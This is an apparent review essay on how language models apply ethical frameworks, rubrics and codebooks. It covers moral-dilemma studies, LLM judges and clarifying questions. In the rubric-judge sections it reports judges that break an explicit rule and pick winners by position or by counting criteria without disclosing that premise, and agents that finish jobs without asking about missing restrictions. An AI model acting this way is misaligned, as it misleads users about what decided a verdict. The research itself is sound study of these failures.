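In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025) put five classic dilemmas, with no ethical theory assigned, to models from eight developers, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the trolley problem, seven of the eight pulled the lever and Mistral's model declined to choose. In a second version, the only way to stop the trolley was to push someone off a footbridge into its path. Six models refused to push, Mistral's again declined to choose, and Gemini pushed, giving as its reason that the numbers were the same.

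Most people also accept the lever and reject the push, and this match is the best evidence that the default resembles lay judgement. A simple count of lives would treat the two versions alike. But philosophers and psychologists have written about this pair of cases for decades, and the models recognised them at once. They may have learned the usual human answer along with the problem. If so, we can infer little from their answers about how they would judge a dilemma nobody has written about.

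All eight models also approved of a man stealing a drug to save his wife's life because he can't afford to buy it. Neuman and colleagues point out that the story steers the reader towards that answer, because the druggist is charging an extreme markup and the man has tried every legal alternative.

The models no longer agreed when they had to compare people. Asked which of nine people to leave out of a lifeboat that holds eight, four models chose an artist, three chose an elderly grandmother, and Claude chose an able-bodied sailor. Claude and Gemini offered to give up their own places, and Grok explicitly kept its own.

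The models' reasoning also changed with the type of question. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. Seven models settled on defecting, mostly because it is the dominant strategy. Models that counted lives in the lever case and invoked rights in the footbridge case reasoned from self-interest when given a table of payoffs. They seem to take a framework from the form of the question.

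Some of the moral priorities the models share are more typical of one part of the public than of people in general. When the researchers asked them to rank five moral values, all eight put care and fairness in the top two places, loyalty and authority next, and purity last. Psychologists associate that profile with political liberals, whereas conservatives tend to weigh the five more evenly. The ranking is only a self-report, but it raises the question of whose common sense the default would reflect.

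This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between eight independent people would be, because the models' training texts overlap. The same is true of the errors that models shared on redefined words.

### Reasons given before and after a choice

A model's default also depends on whether it reasons before it answers. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) wrote 640 dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes fail and where only one of two groups can survive. The groups had one to five members and differed in age, gender, fitness or social status. The model reasoned before deciding in half the runs and explained its decision afterwards in the other half.

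Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the reasons into 16 types. Eight were consequentialist, such as saving the most lives or the people who would contribute most in future. The other eight were deontological, such as treating everyone equally or protecting the vulnerable. The researchers then computed

gap = (share of consequentialist reasons) − (share of deontological reasons)

which runs from −1 to 1. The average across models was 0.05 when they reasoned first and 0.23 when they explained afterwards, or roughly 53% and 62% consequentialist reasons. The paper's abstract describes reasoning beforehand as favouring deontology, but on average the two kinds were nearly balanced. Deontological reasons led clearly only in the dilemmas about gender.

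Deciding before reasoning led models to save fewer people, even though their reasons referred more to outcomes. On a scale where 1 means always saving the larger group, models scored 0.79 when they reasoned first and 0.64 when they decided first. Samway and colleagues suggest that a model that decides first relies on learned associations with kinds of people. It might save one doctor over five criminals, then justify the choice by the doctor's future contribution. This hypothesis fits another of their results, that reasons given before a choice predicted it better than reasons given afterwards.

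The balance of reasons also depended on the case and on training. Every model gave more deontological reasons when the groups were the same size, which is sensible, since counting lives can't settle those cases. In five of six pairs, a model trained to reason at length gave more consequentialist reasons than its ordinary counterpart. Further training on people's preferences between answers made three larger models more deontological and a small one more consequentialist. Developers choose some defaults deliberately, such as tone, but a shift like this could easily be a side effect.

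### Whether a model keeps to one theory

Most moral dilemmas can't show which theory a model is using, because the theories lead to the same choice. An and Du (2026), in *MoralReason*, had Claude Sonnet 4 choose between two actions in 680 dilemmas according to utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics, which asks what a person of good character would do. The three theories led to different choices in only 171 of them.

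On 50 of the cases where the theories disagreed, the choices of a small model, Qwen3-4B, fitted virtue ethics best, with a score of 0.586 against 0.207 for each of the other two theories. This is weak evidence that the model defaults to virtue ethics. The scoring formula makes the three scores add up to 1 and can exaggerate small differences, and An and Du had already tuned the model on examples of all three theories. The model also had only two actions to choose from, so two of the theories will usually agree even when the third doesn't, and a choice that fits virtue ethics often fits one of the others equally well.

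Another approach is to look for ethical theories in the model's reasoning. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (March 2026) had GPT-5 and two open-weight models reason about 1,200 everyday moral situations in four steps, with no theory named. A scoring model divided 100 points among five ethical theories at each step. The highest-scoring theory changed from one step to the next 55.4% to 57.7% of the time, depending on the model, and stayed the same throughout in only 16.4% to 17.8% of runs.

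If the leading theory at each step were picked at random from the five, it would change 80% of the time, and fewer than 1% of runs would keep the same one throughout. The models were therefore more consistent than chance. The leading theory typically received only about 35 of the 100 points, so a slight change of emphasis could count as a switch. The prompt also encouraged some of the switching, because its third step was to evaluate the situation from multiple perspectives. All three models gave utilitarianism its highest average score at that step.

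Mixing theories isn't necessarily a fault. In a smaller experiment with six OpenAI models, Huang and colleagues compared letting the models reason freely with telling them to use a single theory. With the four-step prompt, the models agreed with the human-labelled answers 60.8% of the time when free to mix theories and 53.4% when held to one. This gives some support to the "common sense" label, since the human-labelled answers reflect people's ordinary moral judgements. However, without the four steps, the models scored 53.8% when free to mix, no better than when held to one theory. The single-theory figures are also averages over all five theories, including any that suit everyday situations badly.

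Mixing theories may make a model's judgement easier to overturn. When researchers argued against 40 judgements in three different ways, the models changed their position in 88% of attempts if they had switched theories during the run, and in 68% if they hadn't.

In *Incoherent by Design?* (August 2026), Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum report much worse inconsistency. They wrote three versions of a question for each of four scenarios and three theories, and put them to three small open-weight models. They then translated the answers into formal logic, checked each pair for contradictions, and found a contradiction rate of up to 78%.

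That figure comes from one theory applied to one scenario, in which someone tells their dying mother, who has dementia, that her late husband is at the grocery store. No other scenario averaged more than 33%. Of the 108 pairs in the study's tables, 19 were contradictions, or about 18%.

Even some of those are doubtful. One version of the question presents the lie as a breach of the duty to tell the truth, and another presents telling the truth as a breach of the duty to protect a vulnerable person. Both end with "Is this morally correct?", but "this" refers to lying in the first and to telling the truth in the second. An ordinary reader would find Llama's two published answers compatible, since both treat the lie as a defensible act of compassion and say the verdict depends on the circumstances. Nokhiz and colleagues counted them as conflicting because one linked moral correctness to motives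 and consequences, and the other to an obligation to weigh honesty against harm.

The prompts also never named the theory, to avoid steering the model with a label, so a model that moved from one duty to another was not disobeying an instruction. The study is better read as evidence that small models' default reasoning follows the considerations a question raises. A user who describes a case in the language of duty will tend to get an answer about duty, whether or not they had that framework in mind.

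### Defaults in advice

A model's advice has a default style as well as default content. *Unlikely Storyteller* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared doctors' original replies to 1,000 patient questions from a Chinese medical website with two sets of replies from OpenAI's o3-mini. The model wrote one set with no instructions about style and the other with a prompt that asked for storytelling, empathy, personal detail and clear explanations.

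Storytelling was rare in the doctors' replies and uncommon in the unprompted model's, but frequent when the prompt asked for it. The prompted model also explained more medical terms and more often connected patients' emotions with their symptoms. Wang and colleagues compare the unprompted style to a standard customer-service dialogue. This model could therefore write in a warm, narrative manner when asked, but this was not its default.

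The doctors varied more with the situation, tending to write longer replies when a case was emotionally difficult, whereas the prompted model used much the same manner with everyone. Doctors on such sites work under severe time pressure, so their short replies are a poor guide to how they would choose to write. The researchers measured features of the text, which a language model labelled first and an expert then corrected. They didn't ask patients which replies they preferred or test whether the advice helped. We can also infer little from one model answering medical questions in Chinese about the default approach to psychotherapy or business strategy, where practitioners belong to competing schools.

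### Comparing the default with lay judgement

The models generally save the greater number when nothing else distinguishes the options, reject using a person as a means to do so, and prioritize care and fairness. They differ in whether they choose an artist or a grandmother, and Gemini's willingness to push someone and Mistral's refusals are specific to those models. Within one model, the answer can change with the order of reasoning and the considerations mentioned in the question. "Common sense" is a reasonable name for the shared defaults in easy cases, but there doesn't seem to be a single default in harder ones.

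To find out how closely a model's default matches lay judgement, researchers would have to give the same new dilemmas, in the same words, to models and to representative samples of people in several countries. The dilemmas should be new because a model may know the usual answers to famous ones. The prompt should assign no role or theory, and each model should answer each dilemma several times so that researchers can separate a stable default from noise.

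The researchers should then compare each model with individual people as well as with the majority. If 70% of people choose one option, a typical person agrees with the majority 70% of the time, and a model shouldn't be expected to do much better. They should also test the models on the same dilemmas with instructions to apply each theory. If the default agreed with the majority about as often as a typical person does, and more often than any instructed theory, it would deserve to be called common sense. If this were true only in the United States, the default would reflect only American common sense. And if the models agreed with each other much more than with any group of people, they would have acquired a default in training that no public shares.

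## Whether the model shows that the framework did not decide the case

When a framework doesn't decide a case, a model can still reach a verdict by adding a premise the framework doesn't contain. Users can tolerate not being able to predict this premise if the answer discloses that the model added it, because they can then accept the premise, replace it or amend the framework. They lose that choice when the model presents the verdict as if the framework had produced it.

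### A rubric without a winner

Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, measured this in LLM judges that use a rubric to choose the better of two responses. In their example, someone asks how to get to campus. Response A suggests walking or taking the bus and mentions that walking is free. Response B briefly recommends one option. The rubric has four pass-or-fail criteria. A passes two by naming two travel options and mentioning the cost, and B passes the other two by selecting one option and using at most 12 words.

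The rubric doesn't assign weights to its criteria. If the first two have a weight of 0.35 each and the others 0.15 each, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, B wins by the same margin. Both weightings fit the rubric, so a judge that picks a winner has added a weighting of its own between cost information and brevity.

Pan and colleagues turn this into a test. For each criterion k, let x be +1 if it favours A, −1 if it favours B and 0 if it favours neither, and let w be its weight. A's lead is then

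lead = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The rubric supports a verdict for A only if A leads under every weighting the rubric allows, and a verdict for B only if B does. In the campus example, A's lead is 0.40 under one weighting and −0.40 under the other, so the rubric supports neither verdict. Adding one sentence to the rubric that requires the first two criteria to carry at least 60% of the weight would fix this, because A would then win under every permitted weighting.

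When a rubric's only rule is that every criterion counts for something, a response wins if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each response is better on some criterion, the criteria conflict and the rubric does not decide the case.

### Verdicts that the rule forbade

The researchers built a benchmark, TradeoffBench, from simple tasks such as working out whether 66 or 11 is larger. Its five criteria are correctness, completeness, format, concision and the use of a required word. In the cleanest version of the test, the judges saw only which response was better on each criterion, not the responses themselves. The prompt included the rule above, a ban on weights, priorities and majority voting, and an instruction to answer "underdetermined" if the criteria conflicted.

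Six open-weight models, running without reasoning, picked a winner anyway in some of the 1,345 conflicts, from 9% for Mistral-Small-24B to 81% for GLM-4-9B. Yet all six were right on all 2,855 pairs in which the responses were equal or one was at least as good on everything, so they could apply the easier parts of the rule.

To find out what drove these choices, Pan and colleagues swapped the two responses and asked again. On 577 occasions, counting each model separately, a model chose the same response in both orders. That response always won on more criteria, although the prompt had banned deciding by majority. But many of the other choices depended on position. On 766 of the conflicts, GLM-4-9B chose whichever response came first, both before and after the swap, which no user would accept as a reason if the answer disclosed it.

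This experiment measures how often the judges broke the rule more than whether they left premises unstated, because they had to return only a verdict. With reasoning on, three models broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgements on exact scores, compared with 2,075 with it off.

### Whether the answer states its premise

GPT-6.1 Sol had a more realistic task. It read the full responses for 200 TradeoffBench conflicts, each in both orders. When the prompt included the explicit rule, it never picked a winner. The researchers then removed the rule, asked for a comparison on each criterion and an overall assessment, and let the model explain itself or answer "underdetermined". It picked a winner in 176 of the 400 presentations. In 119 of those, or 29.8% of the 400, it did not state what had settled the conflict, and 52 of the 119 answers contained only the comparisons and a verdict.

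The model detected a conflict in all 400 presentations, as its own comparisons show. Whether it picked a winner depended mostly on how the criteria split.

| Criteria won by each response | Presentations | Picked a winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 148 | 5% |
| 2 and 2 | 24 | 8% |
| 2 and 1 | 156 | 66% |
| 3 and 2 | 6 | 83% |
| 3 and 1 | 42 | 83% |
| 4 and 1 | 24 | 96% |

Whenever the split was uneven and the model picked a winner, it picked the response that had won on more criteria. This is a sensible guess, but it treats all the criteria as equally important. A response with the wrong answer would beat a correct one four to one if it was more complete, shorter and better formatted and contained the required word. Someone who cares mainly about correctness therefore needs to know that the judge decided by counting criteria, even if some readers feel that a four-to-one result needs no explanation.

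The 29.8% figure comes from mechanically generated exercises. GPT-6.1 Sol did much better on real chatbot responses from MultiPref, a dataset of human ratings. It picked a winner in 36 presentations where it had reported a conflict, and its answer stated a premise in 29 of them, left it out in six and was unclear in one. The sample is small and the standard was lenient, since any case-specific reason that linked the choice to a criterion counted as a premise. Still, the result suggests that the model leaves out the premise much less often when it has something substantial to write about.

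A model also can't report a conflict it hasn't detected. On 23 of the MultiPref pairs, four human raters agreed on which response was better on each criterion, and the criteria favoured different responses. Even with the explicit rule in the prompt, GPT-6.1 Sol picked a winner in 16 of 45 valid presentations of these pairs, and Qwen3.8-27B did so in 35 of 46. In those cases, both models had applied the rule correctly to their own scores, which differed from the raters' and contained no conflict.

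### Ten programs with the same guess

A user who suspects a hidden premise might ask the same question several times and see whether the answers disagree. The repeated wrong answers that Wu and Xiao reported when definitions were missing already cast doubt on this method. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested it on programming, where researchers can run two programs to see whether they do the same thing.

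One of their tasks asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote a program that returns the largest number, whether whole or decimal, but the task's tests required the largest whole number. The task description fits both readings, and ten identical answers would not alert the user to the second.

The researchers used ambiguous, incomplete and contradictory versions of 378 short Python tasks from the MBPP benchmark, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B each write ten programs per task. All ten programs behaved identically on the test inputs in 50.3% to 73.0% of tasks, depending on the model and the version.

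In 23% to 55% of the underspecified tasks, the programs all agreed and were all wrong, compared with roughly one task in ten under the original descriptions. Some of that increase was unavoidable, because a contradictory description can make the intended program impossible to guess, and a human programmer would have had to ask. Programs did disagree more on average when the description was underspecified, so disagreement is a useful warning, but agreement does not show that the shared reading is right.

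Some tools make that mistake by design, asking the user a question only if the sampled programs disagree. When Richter and Papadakis simulated such a tool with GPT-4.1-mini, it returned a wrong program without asking a question in 11% to 49.7% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. Drawing more samples helps but costs more. To be 95% confident that the next program has less than a 1% chance of showing a new reading, a user needs about 300 samples per task. For the 378 tasks, that would raise the cost with Claude Sonnet 4.5 from $1.30 to more than $391. Even 300 samples reveal only the readings this model tends to produce, which may not be all the readings the description allows.

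### How often models ask

A clarifying question is the most useful form of disclosure because it comes before the decision. Models ask less often than they should when information is missing. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) removed from each question the thing it was about. Five models asked for clarification or declined on only 33.7% of these questions, and answered the rest. In the 469 cases where a model answered both the complete and the incomplete version, removing the information changed 97 answers from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right.

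Models differ widely in how often they ask for clarification. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each had 100 sessions on underspecified office tasks and could use a tool to ask the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

Failure to recognise the problem is only part of the explanation. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) found that models could often identify an ambiguous question when asked whether it was ambiguous, but overwhelmingly answered such questions directly when simply asked them. Adding retrieved passages to the prompt made clarifying questions even rarer. The paper didn't test codebooks or rubrics, but a long framework in the prompt could easily have the same effect, since it makes a case look answerable.

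Missing information is also harder to notice than ambiguity. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) points out that an ambiguous request contains its competing readings, whereas missing information leaves no trace, and a model can fill it in with an assumed value. For example, "sizeable group" in a codebook is visibly vague, but if the user leaves out the sentence that excludes violent events, nothing in the remaining text shows that a rule is missing.

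The results in *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) fit this distinction. The paper tested agents, which are models that act through software tools, on 48 computer tasks with different parts of the instructions removed. The agents combined five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, with four programs for running them. A run counted as a success only if the agent finished the task and kept to all the intended restrictions, including any removed from its instructions. The last column estimates how much the success rate would have risen if every agent that asked a question had then done as well as it did with full instructions.

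| Instructions | Finished the task | Success | Estimated gain from the questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 12.5% | 24.1 points |
| Background information missing | 21.0% | 19.4% | 9.6 points |
| Restrictions missing | 77.5% | 0.0% | 3.2 points |

The 0% is less damning than it looks, because an agent can hardly be blamed for breaking a restriction it never received. The 77.5% is more worrying, because agents without the restrictions finished as often as they did with complete instructions, so the user would see a completed job and no sign of trouble. The small estimated gain implies that they asked a question in only about 4% of these runs. An exclusion missing from a codebook is a similar gap, because the model can still label every report.

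People aren't a perfect standard here either. In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025), people following a partner's building instructions rarely asked directly about ambiguous wording. They tended to assume one reading and go ahead, while a model sometimes asked.

### What questions and deferrals cost

It is easy to make models ask more questions, but this is often unhelpful. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompting alone led models either to ask about every query or to ask questions too vague to recover the missing information. In the trials of *LHAW* (2026) that contained questions, an LLM judge found that GPT-5.2 had asked unnecessary ones 38% of the time, while Gemini models had asked too little 31% of the time. Models can ask good questions when the gap is obvious. In a block-building task described in *When Contextual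 Inference Fails* (2026), 164 of 168 questions were about the colour or number of blocks that the instruction had left out. *Asking What Matters* (2026) notes that there is little research on whether users know the answers to the questions models ask.

False alarms are the main problem in bulk work. Suppose a codebook settles 950 of 1,000 reports, and a model flags 40 of the other 50, along with 10% of the 950. The researcher then has 135 flags to read, 95 of them mistaken. Most people would stop reading carefully after a few dozen false alarms.

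Deferring on every open case has a large downside too. Pan and colleagues analysed 30,425 comparisons from HUMAINE, a dataset in which people scored two AI systems on four criteria and gave an overall winner. The strict rule, which requires the winner to be no worse on any criterion, decided 78.0% of the comparisons. Choosing whichever system won on more criteria decided 87.8%, and when the person had an overall preference, this rule contradicted it only 1.9% of the time. For most purposes, avoiding so few errors would not justify leaving a fifth of the cases undecided.

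Majority verdicts that would not hold under every weighting between 20% and 40% per criterion made up 8.3% of the verdicts but contained 54% of the errors. Someone who knew which verdicts depended on the added premise could therefore find more than half the mistakes by rereading a twelfth of the cases, which is a good argument for completing the framework openly. The benefit may be smaller when a model scores the criteria, because in these comparisons each person's own scores fed into the rule. In MultiPref, replacing a rater's scores with the average of three other raters' scores raised disagreement with that rater's overall preference from 0.6% to 28.8%.

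Stating an assumption doesn't make the answer better. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, removed details such as the time period or the technical terms from questions to deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. The agents usually answered without any sign of noticing the gap. When they did notice, they mostly stated an assumption and carried on, and in three of four conditions those reports lost more quality than the ones with no stated assumption. The researchers suggest this is because the agents noticed mainly the harder gaps. But a reader can at least see a stated assumption and correct it. Checking the citations would not reveal a wrong assumption, because their accuracy stayed about the same even when the report answered a different question from the one the user had in mind.

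For a large labelling job, it usually makes sense to let the model use a stated premise to decide cases the framework leaves open, and mark them for review. Interrupting the job to ask a question is worthwhile when the answer would affect many cases or a wrong decision would be hard to undo.

### What a fair test of disclosure would measure

A test that contains only open cases rewards a model for flagging everything. *CLEAT* (2026), which describes a method for training agents to ask questions, reports that methods with similar rates of asking on vague instructions can differ substantially in how well they tell vague instructions from complete ones. A fair test therefore needs cases that the framework settles as well as cases that it doesn't, and two rates:

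silent completion rate = open cases decided without a stated premise / all open cases

false-alarm rate = settled cases reported as open / all settled cases

A model that always defers scores 0% on the first measure and 100% on the second. On TradeoffBench, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 29.8% and 0% without the explicit rule. It also helps to report silence as a share of the verdicts given, because otherwise a model can look candid just by rarely giving one. For GPT-6.1 Sol, that share was 119 of 176, or 68%.

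The prompt should leave room for an explanation without asking whether the case is open, since Su and Cardie's models did much better when asked. People should decide independently which cases the framework settles, so that the test also catches conflicts the model overlooks. The open cases should include contradictory criteria as well as missing ones. On *SCICONVBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of conversations that set up scientific computing tasks, GPT-5.2 scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro at drawing out missing information (52.7% to 41.7%) but lower at resolving contradictions (56.0% to 82.7%).

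Pan and colleagues checked whether a premise appeared in the answer, not whether it decided the case. Samway and colleagues give grounds for doubt, since they found that reasons given after a choice predict it less well than reasons given before it. Researchers could test a stated premise with a second case. If a judge chose the longer of two responses and said that correctness takes priority over brevity, its verdict should change when the longer response is the incorrect one. If the verdict stays the same, the stated premise has misled the user about what decided the case, which may be worse than stating no premise because it invites trust.

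## Whether more capable models remove the dependence

Many of the failures described so far came from small models or from ones that are now several generations old. More capable models may not fix all of them. To apply a framework, a model has to follow the rules in its prompt and know any rules the prompt leaves out, and these two abilities needn't improve together. Suppose a codebook excludes violent events from "protest", but the team's coders have an unwritten habit of ignoring minor scuffles when they apply this rule. A more capable model should be better at applying the written exclusion, but it is less clear how it would find out about the coders' habit.

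### The cost of reasoning training in 2025

Some evidence from 2025 suggested that models got worse at following instructions as they got better at reasoning. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 23 open models trained to reason at length before answering. Their benchmark, MathIF, has 420 mathematics problems, each with one to three extra instructions, such as avoiding commas or writing only in lower case. The best model, Qwen3-14B, followed all its instructions on 50.71% of the problems. Larger models did not always do better, as a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek scored 41.43% and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 44.05%.

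The reasoning training seemed to be part of the cause. On two general tests of instruction following, reasoning models did clearly worse than ordinary models built on the same base. Compliance also fell as the reasoning got longer, perhaps because more text separated the instruction from the answer. Limiting reasoning length improved compliance but made the models worse at mathematics.

Some frameworks, such as a legal test with ordered steps, also prescribe how to reason. In *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave six open models 300 questions with an instruction about form, such as a language or a word limit. On average, the models followed the instruction 57.3% of the time when it applied to the final answer, but only 15.6% of the time when it applied to the reasoning. No model ever reasoned entirely in capitals when told to. The researchers left out closed models such as Claude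 because their developers did not make the full reasoning available.

These instructions were unrelated to the problems the models were solving. A model can solve an algebra problem without thinking about commas, but it can hardly decide whether a report describes a protest under a codebook without thinking about the codebook. The two studies are therefore better evidence about side instructions than about the definitions in a framework.

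### Later evidence on carrying out a stated rule

Training can remove much of the failure that Kwon and colleagues found. Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, used the same benchmark with Qwen3-32B. When the model broke an instruction in its reasoning, an editor (a program or another model) replaced the first words that broke it, and the model continued from there. The replacements averaged less than two tokens, and training then made the model more likely to produce those tokens. Compliance with the instructions rose from 13% to 97%, while accuracy on the underlying questions barely changed.

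The gains were smaller on kinds of instruction not included in training, where compliance rose from 2% to 34%. A variant trained on a fixed set of corrections complied less often with the familiar instructions (87%) but more often with the new ones (68%). A score of 97% can therefore mean that the model has learned six particular instructions, just as fine-tuning on one codebook taught models its labels without making them better at following a changed definition.

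Current models can follow short, explicit rules almost perfectly. GPT-6-astra followed 99.8% of the redefinitions in Wu and Xiao's test, and three models that reasoned before answering broke Pan and colleagues' rule against picking a winner in only 2 of 9,720 judgements. Reasoning helped in the second case, probably because the models were reasoning about the rule itself.

Long lists of rules are still a problem. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, a study from 2026, five models each wrote short essays under 10 to 160 simultaneous rules, most of which required or banned particular words. By 80 rules, no model produced a single essay that met them all. This is a harsh standard. If a model kept each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would keep all 80 in fewer than 2% of essays, because

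0.95⁸⁰ ≈ 0.017

But the same thing happened when the researchers counted only five rules that were in every prompt, such as the number of paragraphs and the closing sentence. The extra rules must have made it harder to follow all five at once. A codebook with 80 rules is easier in one respect, since only a few apply to any one report, but the model still has to find those few.

### Giving familiar operators new meanings

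A model that gives the right answer may have used the rules in its prompt or remembered similar rules from training. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separated these possibilities with a small programming language based on C. The prompt contained a program and a complete set of formal rules for running it, and the model had to predict the final values of the variables.

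The researchers changed the rules in two ways. In one version, they swapped the meanings of familiar operators, so that "+" meant subtract, "−" meant add, and 5 + 2 equalled 3. In the other, they replaced the operators and keywords with characters from the ancient Caucasian Albanian script. A model has almost certainly never seen one of these characters used for addition, so it can only get the meaning from the supplied rules.

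The new symbols test whether a model can use supplied rules when its memory is no help. The swapped operators require the same calculations, but now the model also has a strong memory of the wrong meaning. If it does much worse with swapped operators than with new symbols, the familiar meaning is the likely reason, because difficulty with formal rules would lower both scores. (As a further check, most of the models could match a rule to its description in English almost perfectly.)

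The table gives results on 162 short programs written by people. Where a cell has two figures, each is for a different formal notation. One notation breaks the rules into finer steps than the other.

| Model | No rules supplied | Ordinary rules | Swapped operators | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, told to reason step by step | 75% | 75% / 77% | 3% / 2% | 56% / 48% |
| DeepSeek's reasoning version of Qwen-32B | 84% | 93% / 95% | 21% / 3% | 72% / 77% |
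| QwQ-32B | 93% | 98% / 98% | 71% / 7% | 82% / 86% |
| o3-mini | 94% | 100% / 100% | 41% / 63% | 84% / 95% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 99% / 100% | 79% / 79% | 94% / 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% | 100% / 99% | 97% / 98% | 94% / 100% |

All six models did nearly as well with no rules as with the ordinary ones, so their scores under ordinary rules are weak evidence that they used the rules. The last two columns are much better evidence. Llama could run about half the programs with new symbols but almost none with swapped operators, so the operators' familiar meanings lowered its score by about 50 points. They barely lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score.

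Step-by-step reasoning did not overcome the operators' familiar meanings. It raised Llama's score under ordinary rules from 29% to 75% in one notation, but Llama's score with swapped operators stayed below 5%. Models trained to reason did better overall, but their results varied widely. QwQ-32B's score fell from 71% in one notation to 7% in another, which suggests that even a model that can follow unfamiliar rules may do so only in some notations.

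Gemini also succeeded only on fairly short programs. On machine-generated programs with a median length of 794 lines, it scored 69% under ordinary rules but only 26% and 39% with swapped operators. In a harder task on the short programs, models had to list every rule they applied and every intermediate value. Gemini did best, with 35%, and swapping the operators did not lower its score. On this task, the number of steps was a bigger obstacle than the operators' familiar meanings.

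These results support the view that familiar meanings can override a stated framework, though one model in 2025 had almost no such problem on short tasks. Thimmaiah and colleagues did not test any of the 2026 flagship models. Success on this test also would not guarantee success with a codebook, because formal rules are unambiguous while a codebook's definitions need interpretation.

### Stating the rule more firmly

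Stating a rule more firmly can also improve compliance. In *IH-BENCHMARK*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) gave 32 model configurations a constraint in the system prompt, such as a forbidden word, and then had the user ask directly for something that would break it. Average compliance was 78.3% when the constraint was stated simply, and 93.2% when the prompt also closed loopholes and told the model to ignore attempts to override the constraint.

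Average compliance fell to 85.0% with the strictest version. That version also gave the model a scripted refusal, and a response passed only if it both kept to the constraint and used the script, so the fall doesn't show that models broke the original constraint more often. DeepSeek V3.1 dropped from 88.6% to 41.1%, and many of its failures may have been refusals in its own words.

Firmer wording helped most with models that did badly on the simple version. Qwen 3 235B rose from 33.1% to 70.6%, while GPT 5.4 was already at 98.4% and could only rise to 100%. This suggests that capable models need less emphasis, at least when the rule is explicit and someone openly asks them to break it. The benchmark did not test whether firmer wording also helps models apply a definition that departs from ordinary usage.

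### Grading with the official answer and without it

Grading can test whether capability makes up for missing information, because researchers can remove parts of the marking scheme and see which models still grade well. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) kept the marking scheme fixed and varied the judge. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. The same six configurations then graded all the answers. Differences between answers accounted for 95.6% of the variance in scores, and differences between judges for 0.2%.

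The more expensive judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, differed from the average of the cheaper judges by no more than the cheaper judges differed from one another. Extra effort improved Luna's answers by up to 14.3% of full marks but changed the average grade each judge gave by less than 1%.

Lin then removed parts of the marking scheme for 12 of the questions. Removing the criteria and levels made no measurable difference as long as the judges still had the official answer. When Lin removed that too, the scores became more generous and much less consistent. Reliability fell from 0.888 to 0.628, on a scale where 1 means the judges are interchangeable.

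How much judges lost without the official answer depended on whether they could work it out themselves. On a mathematics question, they still separated strong and weak answers as well as before. On questions where they could check an answer only against the official one, the spread between the writers' scores shrank to about a third of its previous size. Reasoning effort also began to matter again. Luna's grades differed from those given under the full marking scheme by an average of 14.3% of full marks at low effort and 11.4% at high effort. Capability therefore made up for some of the missing information, but most of the gap remained.

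No human examiner graded these answers, so although the judges agreed with one another, they could all have applied the marking scheme differently from a human marker. The comparison of how well the judges separated answers used only five questions.

### Where judges and human raters part

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared human raters with three language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) and two models that return probabilities for a fixed list of answers and write no text (Jev and Perplexity's Decider). Seven of the nine datasets mostly used graded levels, such as 1 to 5 for grammar. On six of those seven, Jev and all three language models rated the work lower on average than the human raters did.

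The shortfall was largest on ELLIPSE, a set of essays by people learning English. In the human ratings, 36.3% of the scores were at level 4 or 5, but neither Jev nor any of the language models gave those levels more than 4.2% of the time. Gemini matched the human score exactly 29.8% of the time, and the other two language models did so about 15% of the time. One human rater matched the rounded average of the others 51.4% of the time.

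Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters followed conventions that were missing from the judges' instructions. For example, the top level for grammar was labelled "native-like". Taken literally, that would rule out most learners, but a rater who has read hundreds of learners' essays might give it to the best essays. If so, the judges applied the wording more strictly than the raters did.

Neither more effort nor each company's higher-priced tier removed the shortfall. These results are weaker evidence about capability than they seem, because the higher-tier models from Google and DeepSeek were older than the cheaper ones, and the researchers tested no flagship model such as GPT-5.6 Sol.

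The account has other weaknesses, and the researchers call it exploratory. They thought of it after seeing the errors, and shared training data or a general tendency to avoid top marks could produce the same pattern. Nearly half of the ELLIPSE ratings fell halfway between two levels, and rounding them up made every judge look about a quarter of a level harsher than it would have against the unrounded averages. The judges also read the researchers' own version of each rubric, not the raters' original instructions, which may contain the missing convention on some datasets. In that case, a user could fix the problem by pasting in the original instructions.

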